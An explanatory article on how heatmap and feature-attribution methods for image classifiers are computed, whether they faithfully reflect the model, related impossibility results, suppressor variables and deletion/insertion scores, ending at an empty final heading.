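# Are visual explanations of classifiers faithful, and how do plausible plots mislead people?

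## What plots of a classifier show and what it means for them to be faithful

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and gives a score to each of several categories. The best-known image classifiers are neural networks, which hold millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one photograph was labelled "cat" and another "dog". Researchers have therefore built separate procedures that run on a finished model and produce an account of its decisions, called a post hoc explanation. For images, this is usually a heatmap, or saliency map. The procedure gives each pixel a number, its attribution, for how much it matters to one category's score, and software shows these numbers as colours over the photograph. Engineers, doctors and lay people use heatmaps, charts and short rules to judge whether to trust a model, but all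 of these can look convincing whether or not they match what the model computes.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took a photograph of a cat and a dog and computed a heatmap for the category "tiger cat". The warm colours fell on the cat. When they computed one for "boxer", a breed of dog, the colours fell on the dog. A viewer who sees the first heatmap will conclude that the model relied on the cat, which is right only if three conditions hold. First, the score for "tiger cat" must change when the cat's pixels change, and must depend on them more than on the rest of the photograph. Second, the colours must come from the model's computation, because a procedure that only traced outlines would also highlight a shape as conspicuous as the cat. Third, the score used for the heatmap must be the one that determined the label.

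A heatmap for a class can highlight the right object even when that class's score did not determine the model's output. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog by amounts too small to see, until VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was then about 10⁻¹⁶ and that of "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmaps for those two classes still highlighted the cat and the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues counted this as robustness, which is correct if the heatmaps are used to locate animals. However, they are useless as an account of the decision, because they don't show why the model labelled the image "airliner".

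### How each method computes its heatmap

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the numbers that make up the input, one per pixel and colour channel, and let S be the raw score of one category. An attribution method assigns each xᵢ an attribution Rᵢ, which many programs draw in red if xᵢ raises the score and in blue if it lowers it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that every method has n unknowns and only one output, so infinitely many sets of attributions are possible. Each method picks one set by choosing a particular question about S to answer, and these questions differ more than the resulting plots do.

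The oldest of the common heatmaps uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a model whose score S is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A weighted sum also approximates a neural network for images very close to a given photograph. Its weights are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, which together form the gradient. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues compute all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, drop the signs, and keep the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

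The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at", which claims more than the formula shows. A pixel can strongly affect the output and have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map would be black, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

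Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For example, the function f = 3a + b + 2c outputs 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 when a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.5.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The gradient ranks a first and b last, while gradient times input ranks b first and c last. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows that raising a by a small fixed amount would increase the output more than raising b or c by the same amount. Gradient times input shows how much each feature contributed to the output of 9, and more than half came from b. If both were drawn as heatmaps, b would be the darkest spot in the first and the brightest in the second, and viewers couldn't tell from the colours which quantity they were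 looking at.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, so the next dollar is better invested there. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. They add that multiplying the gradient by the input often makes image heatmaps sharper, but that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph.

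Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat-function problem by looking at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of every feature; for photographs it is usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

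Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

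The choice of baseline can change which features appear to matter. With all features at zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (3, 5, 1) for the running example, the same as gradient times input. With all features at 1 as the baseline, where the output is 6, it gives (0, 4, −1). These add up to 3, the difference between the example's output and the baseline's, but a now has no attribution and c has a negative one. Both results are correct for their own baselines. In a photograph with a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero, even if the network uses it to recognize a black cat.

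Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, modified the backward pass instead, and called the result guided backpropagation. When ordinary backpropagation reaches a ReLU unit, it passes the derivative down only if the unit was active for this photograph. Guided backpropagation adds a condition, that the derivative arriving from above must itself be positive:

Rˡ = Rˡ⁺¹ if the unit was active and Rˡ⁺¹ > 0, and otherwise 0

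where Rˡ⁺¹ is the signal arriving at the unit and Rˡ the signal leaving it on the way down. The aim was to keep out signals from neurons that lower the activation under study, and the pictures did become much cleaner. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, describe them as highlighting mostly the edges of important features. The price is that the numbers are no longer derivatives of the score. Springenberg and colleagues say so themselves, calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. A bright pixel therefore no longer means that a small change there would move the score by a corresponding amount, and, as Wang and colleagues note, the map cannot identify evidence against the category.

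Grad-CAM, the method behind the glowing cat, traces back only part of the way to the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns in successive layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image a pattern turned up. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the derivative of S with respect to every cell of each feature map Aᵏ.
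2. Average these derivatives over the grid, which gives one weight wₖ per feature map.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

For VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. The soft, rounded outline of the familiar red blob comes from that enlargement. (A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the blob by the guided backpropagation map to bring back fine detail such as the cat's stripes.)

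The formula also explains the airliner photograph. S is the raw score, before the final step that compares the categories and turns their scores into probabilities. The heatmap for "tiger cat" therefore shows where any support for "tiger cat" lies, however weak, but not how far ahead "airliner" was. The network's decision was "airliner", so the "tiger cat" map doesn't fit Selvaraju and colleagues' description of it as showing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision".

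Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier really locates the object in a photograph or only uses the surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, ran the classifier again, recorded the result, and moved the square to the next position. The attribution of a patch is the drop in the score:

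R = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. This is more direct evidence about the face than a gradient can give, because the face was actually removed from the image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the label depended most on the wheel. So a plot can correctly show what activates part of a network without showing what the classification depends on.

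Occlusion also has weaknesses. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier may behave erratically on such out-of-distribution inputs. The result also depends on the size of the square. When Ancona and colleagues tried squares of several sizes, the attributions concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only with the bigger ones. Someone who expects the plot to highlight the main subject can therefore get that result by enlarging the square.

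LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many patches of an image at once. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a photograph, LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one on-off input per patch. The fit counts copies more heavily the more they resemble the original, and allows at most K nonzero weights. The resulting picture shows the patches with the largest weights.

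The weighted sum is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. A LIME heatmap depicts the surrogate exactly, but it depicts the network only as far as the two agree near this photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists as a drawback that the surrogate and the network can be very different. Many LIME pictures also look neat, with a few patches cut out of the scene, partly because of the user's choice of K.

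SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The exact calculation starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. These averages add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The exact calculation is infeasible for images, since a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Approximations use sampling or treat groups of pixels as single features.

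On the running example, with zero standing for absence, occlusion of one feature at a time, LIME with enough weights and the Shapley value all return (3, 5, 1), as gradient times input does. They must agree here because the model is a weighted sum, but their results can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature, because whichever one switches second produces the change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle the choice.

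### One decision or the whole model

All of these heatmaps are local explanations. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes a local explanation as one that accounts for a specific decision, and a global explanation as one that accounts for the model's overall decision-making process. A heatmap of one cat photograph supports no conclusion about the next cat photograph. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's SP-LIME procedure gives a wider view by selecting a set of representative, non-redundant predictions for the user to inspect, but the user still has to generalise from them.

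Global plots show a model's overall behaviour. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies. Global plots suit models that work on tables, because a feature such as age means the same thing in every row, whereas the same pixel can show different things in different photographs.

Rules can explain a single prediction or the whole model. An anchor explains the model's answer for one input by giving a short if-then condition under which that answer rarely changes, while a decision tree can be fitted as a surrogate for the whole model. Because a tree or a list of rules can make predictions itself, one can count how often it agrees with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define this rate as fidelity.

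The words "local" and "global" have a second use in this literature, which can confuse readers. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, because it describes tiny changes around the input, and gradient times input a global one, because it describes the whole effect of a feature against a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the terms the same way and recommends comparing the two groups separately. Both kinds of attribution concern a single decision, so both are local in the ordinary sense. In the running example, the terms are even the reverse of their ordinary meanings, because the "local" gradient (3, 1, 2) is the same for every input and so describes the whole model, while the "global" contributions (3, 5, 1) hold only for this input.

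### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Others define faithfulness slightly differently. Selvaraju and colleagues want an explanation to explain the function the model has learned. Kares and colleagues, who use fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, want it to reflect the model's predictions. Matching predictions is a weaker requirement, since a surrogate model can make the same predictions through a different process.

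An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several heatmap methods with that of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, and the edges it marked often fell on parts of the image that seemed relevant to the predicted category. A viewer who saw the edges of an animal marked in this way could wrongly conclude that the picture showed a classifier had relied on the animal.

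Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but unconvincing. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a gradient map leaves out only the model's constant term. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if the weights are random, this map is white noise. Multiplying the weights by a photograph of a cat makes the cat visible in the noise, because the photograph is one of the two factors. The resulting numbers are still correct, since they are the contributions that add up to the score, apart from the constant. But a viewer would be wrong to infer from them that the model had learned something about cats.

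An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous than one that is faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. Some systems are especially likely to produce such explanations. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to write similar ones, which may not describe how the classifier it accompanies works.

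They therefore argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues similarly object that judging heatmaps by eye favours methods that match the viewer's expectations and may penalise those that reflect the network more closely.

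Even better performance by users proves nothing about faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg have a neat thought experiment to show it. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon trust the classifier when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they do not, and they will make better decisions. Yet the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. (The system would need to know when the classifier is wrong, but any correlation between good-looking highlights and correct answers has the same effect on a smaller scale.)

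*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a language model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier traced the tests then in use to three assumptions. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This is doubtful as stated, since two computer programs can produce the same sorted list by different steps. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if its outputs for them are similar, so explanations should not change much between near-identical photographs. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently to the output, so removing the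 parts with the highest attributions should change the output most. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and min(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample to it.

In an early test on 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference for faithfulness and measured how closely other heatmaps matched its ranking of image regions. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. The team concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but both correlations are low, since 1 would mean an identical ranking. Part of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself, because its results depend on the size of the square used to cover parts of the image.

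Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong standard. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could understand for a deep network. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks or regions of the input a method is faithful enough to be useful. For instance, a method might explain question-answering models poorly but still be useful for models that judge whether a film review is favourable.

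## What mathematics proves about heatmap methods

Whether a heatmap is faithful enough depends on what its viewer wants to find out. Viewers often want to know how the model's output would change if a feature changed a little. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval, and an engineer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted chance of disease. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, using integrated gradients or SHAP to answer such questions is no better than guessing.

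### One attribution, two slopes

The proof uses two properties that both methods have. One is completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues also allow a baseline made up of many inputs, such as the training data, and then use the average output over all of them:

R₁ + … + Rₙ = S(x) − average of S over the baseline

The other property is linearity. A method is linear if it treats separate features separately. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. (The model itself need not be linear.)

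When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the attribution must be the output at 1 minus the output at 0, however the output varies in between.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 − 5x up to x = 0.5, then x | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

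The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 for both. But g peaks at x = 0.75 and is falling at x = 1. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. If x were an applicant's credit score, a higher score would help the applicant under f and hurt them under g, even though the attributions are the same.

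The function x − x² gets an attribution of zero, although even a small change in x changes its output. The last function in the table equals f everywhere near the input, yet its attribution is −2 because the two functions differ at the baseline.

The example with f and g also works when the input has many more features, such as a photograph with a million pixels. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a model ignores every feature but one, any method that is complete and gives ignored features zero must give the remaining feature the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

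*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters. Fixing that feature at its current value guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features' values, while changing it can alter the prediction. In one example, the model's output has limited steepness, so sudden jumps in the output do not explain the zero score.

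### Why the answer can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the viewer as running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises as a feature increases near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The viewer sees the attributions but not the model, and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability t that can be any function of the attributions.

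Two numbers measure the quality of the test. Specificity is the probability of rightly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rightly rejecting it. Both refer to the least favourable model, since a good test should work for every model the viewer might meet. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and a viewer who always rejects has 0 and 1. For any rule that ignores the model, the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear method does better:

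specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The last step of the proof compares two models with the same attribution, one rising at the input and one falling. The viewer sees the same number for both and so rejects with the same probability t. Specificity is then at most 1 − t and sensitivity at most t, so their sum is at most 1.

It is harder to show that such a pair always exists. Bilodeau and colleagues start from any behaviour near the input and any attribution. They keep the model unchanged near the input and attach a straight line further out. The line's slope affects the output at the baseline, so they adjust it until the attribution has the value they chose. The last function in the table has this form. Linearity lets them repeat the construction for each feature and add up the results.

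The construction needs two assumptions:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that is not almost black itself.
- The class of possible models must include functions that behave as required near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units can represent such functions exactly if they are large enough.

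### Worst cases, simpler models and direct queries

An obvious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Nobody picks a trained network in order to fool its viewers, and real networks may rarely resemble the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. One family they consider contains the functions ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. With an input of 1 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average between ½ and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for about 30 percent of these functions. (The published proof drops the baseline's average at one step, so the result does not hold for every baseline.)

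They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For individual features, they tested how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also near chance on images. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary networks. The image results are harder to apply because each feature was a single pixel, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

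Restricting the class of models helps. If the model is a weighted sum, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope, so a viewer can work out what changing that feature would do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to nearly linear models. For methods that are complete and linear and give zero to ignored features, the attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose size depends on how strongly the model curves. For g, the slope times the distance is −1 and the remainder is 2, so the attribution is 1. The remainder can be large for a deep network, which can curve a great deal between a black image and a photograph.

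They conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive and propose building attributions up from simple step functions. In the simplest version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature held at its value. But this attribution is also 1 for both f and g, so giving up completeness is not enough to reveal the slope.

Another reply is that the methods correctly account for a different quantity, the total change in output between the baseline and the input, which for g is a rise of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that integrated gradients and Shapley values are both averages, and neither singles out the slope at the input. By this argument, viewers are mistaken when they treat the total as a prediction of what would happen if the input changed.

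The gradient gives the slope, which distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes it can fail badly. At x = 1 the slope of g is −1, which suggests that lowering x to 0.25 would raise the output to 1.75, but the output falls to 0.625.

The most direct solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether altering a pixel by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. Since the output cannot jump, any such effect must extend over part of the range, so randomly chosen changes will probably reveal it. About a dozen runs give a 90 percent chance of finding it. For ten pixels that may vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, with no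 false alarms for a model that ignores the pixels. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this guarantee is practical for a tiny watermark but not for a whole photograph.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

The impossibility theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the method is not complete. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) noticed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation's sharp pictures hardly change when the user asks about a different category. Pictures from DeconvNet, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, hardly change either. Nie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, guided backpropagation reproduces the input image.

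The methods differ only in which signals a ReLU unit passes back towards the pixels.

| Method | The signal passes a ReLU unit if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active for this image |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit was active and the signal is positive |

To analyze guided backpropagation, the proof starts with a small, untrained network. The network compares each patch y of the image with many filters w, which are small patterns of weights. A unit is active if its filter matches the patch, meaning that w · y is positive. The score of a category is the sum of the active units' outputs, each multiplied by a weight v. The filters and weights are random numbers that average zero.

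1. The signal that reaches a unit from the score is v. Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so the average signal is positive. It is also the same for every category.
2. The signal continues only through filters that were active on the patch. Each of these adds its own pattern w to the picture at that place.
3. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all lie on the same side as y. In their average, the sideways parts cancel and only the direction of y remains. If a patch has two pixels with values 3 and 4, the average active filter has values in the ratio 3 to 4.
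4. Each patch therefore produces a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the photograph. Nothing in the result depends on the category.

With the ordinary gradient, negative signals survive the first step, so the average signal is zero and the picture is random noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, because it lets inactive filters contribute and these cancel the active ones. If the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small area, DeconvNet instead shows the photograph with some odd textures. The largest output usually comes from an active unit, so pooling excludes most of the inactive ones.

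The argument holds only if the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, the patches have similar overall strength, and there are many filters compared with the number of pixels each one covers. Convolutional networks can easily meet the last condition because each filter covers only a few pixels. In a network where each unit takes the entire image as input, Nie and colleagues got only noise from guided backpropagation, even with 4,096 units.

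Trained networks violate the assumption of random weights, so Nie and colleagues offer an approximation for them rather than a proof. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so patches without such patterns drop out and the method recovers only part of the image. In VGG-16, the weights into the later layers have very similar distributions from one unit to the next, which would explain why the category still makes little difference. To test this, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the pictures from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

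*When Explanations Lie* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider group of methods without assuming random weights. Many of these methods in effect multiply a chain of matrices, one per layer, that contain no negative numbers. The product approaches a rank-1 matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, so any signal v that enters at the top comes out as c multiplied by the number γᵀv. Asking about another category then only makes the same picture brighter or dimmer, a difference that software usually removes by rescaling the brightness. In two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all but one of the modified methods tested converged in this way.

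In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed RectGrad, which passes a signal back only where the product of the unit's activity and the signal exceeds a threshold. They argued that Nie and colleagues' result does not apply to RectGrad because the method does not meet its assumptions. But *When Explanations Lie* lists RectGrad among the methods that fail to react properly when the network's weights are randomised, so avoiding those assumptions did not make it faithful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the existing theories each explain individual behaviours but do not provide sufficient guarantees for these methods as a group.

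### Weight on features that carry no information

Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier on small photographs after replacing the top left corner of each with random noise. The gradient maps highlighted the noise even though it was unrelated to the labels, and the researchers called the maps untruthful. But a correctly computed gradient is the exact derivative of the score, so the score did respond to the noise. The maps mislead only viewers who assume that a bright pixel carries information about the label.

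Sometimes a model even ought to respond to such a feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a case with two features. The label z is either 1 or −1. The feature x₁ contains the label plus some noise, and x₂ contains only the noise:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = noise

On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting the label. But a model that computes x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and gets every case right. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution equal to its value, and x₂ an attribution equal to minus its value. SHAP does the same if both features average zero. Here are two cases with the label 1:

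| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

When the noise is −2, the suppressor x₂ looks like the only evidence for the label, and the feature that contains the label looks like evidence against it. The attributions still describe the model correctly, because replacing x₂ by zero would change the score to −1 and make the prediction wrong. But it does not follow that x₂ has anything to do with the label.

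*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution chart shows age as important. A doctor could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. In hiring, an auditor who sees weight on a protected attribute such as sex might conclude that the model discriminates by it. But the model may be using that weight to remove the attribute's influence from another feature, and the weight alone doesn't show which is happening.

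Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. This requirement is stricter than faithfulness, and debatable, because it concerns the data as well as the model. A method that gave x₂ zero importance would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. The phrase "the model uses x₂" is also ambiguous, because editing x₂ alone changes the score, but a change in the noise affects both features equally and leaves the score the same.

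Wilming and colleagues calculated that when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor weight, and this weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Ranking the features and keeping only the top ones therefore does not solve the problem. Simple models have the same problem, because the weights of the best linear model are misleading in the same way.

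Some methods, such as Pattern, do give the suppressor zero. Pattern measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output is z, which is unrelated to the noise, so x₂ gets zero. Pattern needs data as well as the model, because the weights 1 and −1 would mean something different if the two features were independent. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to more complex models by converting the weights of a local surrogate, such as LIME's. This method gave fewer false attributions than competing methods on a benchmark with known answers.

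Correlated features also make rankings unstable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and another equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then simultaneously match each model, stay the same across models and avoid ties between features. Averaging the attributions over many trained models makes them stable, but it leaves such features tied.

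It is less clear how much suppressors matter in photographs. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, making it a useful clue. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it could act only as a suppressor. A third had no watermarks. If suppression explained the attributions, the watermark should have received clearly more importance after training on the second version than after training on the third.

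Five methods, including integrated gradients and DeconvNet, highlighted the watermark in test images whichever version of the training data the classifier had learned from. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3 percent. Yet the classifiers trained with the clue had clearly learned to use it, and they did much worse on evenly marked photographs. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly react to conspicuous structures in the image. In a related test, the methods gave watermarks much less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels, although this choice doesn't affect how well the watermark distinguishes cats from dogs.

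## How faithfulness is scored by removing parts of the input

For an ordinary trained network, there is no correct heatmap to compare others with, so researchers remove the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and measure how far the classifier's output falls. Many earlier evaluations checked whether the bright area fell on the object that people had outlined. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, so this check would penalise a heatmap that correctly highlighted the road. They proposed two scores that need no human judgement, deletion and insertion, and both are still among the most widely used.

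### Deletion and insertion

Deletion works as follows.

1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixels with a fixed colour such as black, run the classifier, and record the probability p of the category.
3. Replace the next pixels as well, and continue until nothing of the photograph is left.
4. Average the recorded probabilities.

For a photograph x with N pixels, the formula is

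deletion = (1/N) × Σₖ p(x with the top k pixels replaced), for k = 1 to N

This average is the area under the curve that plots the probability against the share of pixels removed. A low value is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high value is good:

insertion = (1/N) × Σₖ p(blank image with the top k pixels restored), for k = 1 to N

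In practice, testers change a few percent of the pixels at each step.

Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels by attribution. If all attributions are positive, squaring them makes a heatmap look much more concentrated but leaves its scores the same. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂), but the scores can't show which is better. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so removing the features in either order gives the same result.

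Deletion and insertion scores can conflict. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the classifier needs only one of them to label it "dog". A heatmap that ranks one dog first and the other last scores well on insertion, because restoring one dog is enough, but badly on deletion, because the other dog stays visible until the end. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related effect on 1,000 photographs. Deletion scores improved when the same method produced sharper maps, and insertion scores improved when it produced coarser ones.

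Petsiuk and colleagues also had to decide what to replace removed pixels with. If an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain grey canvas, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon, so for insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings, and they wrote that here "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But, as with occlusion, the probability may fall only because the altered image looks strange, and the curve doesn't show when this happens.

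### Different replacements, different winners

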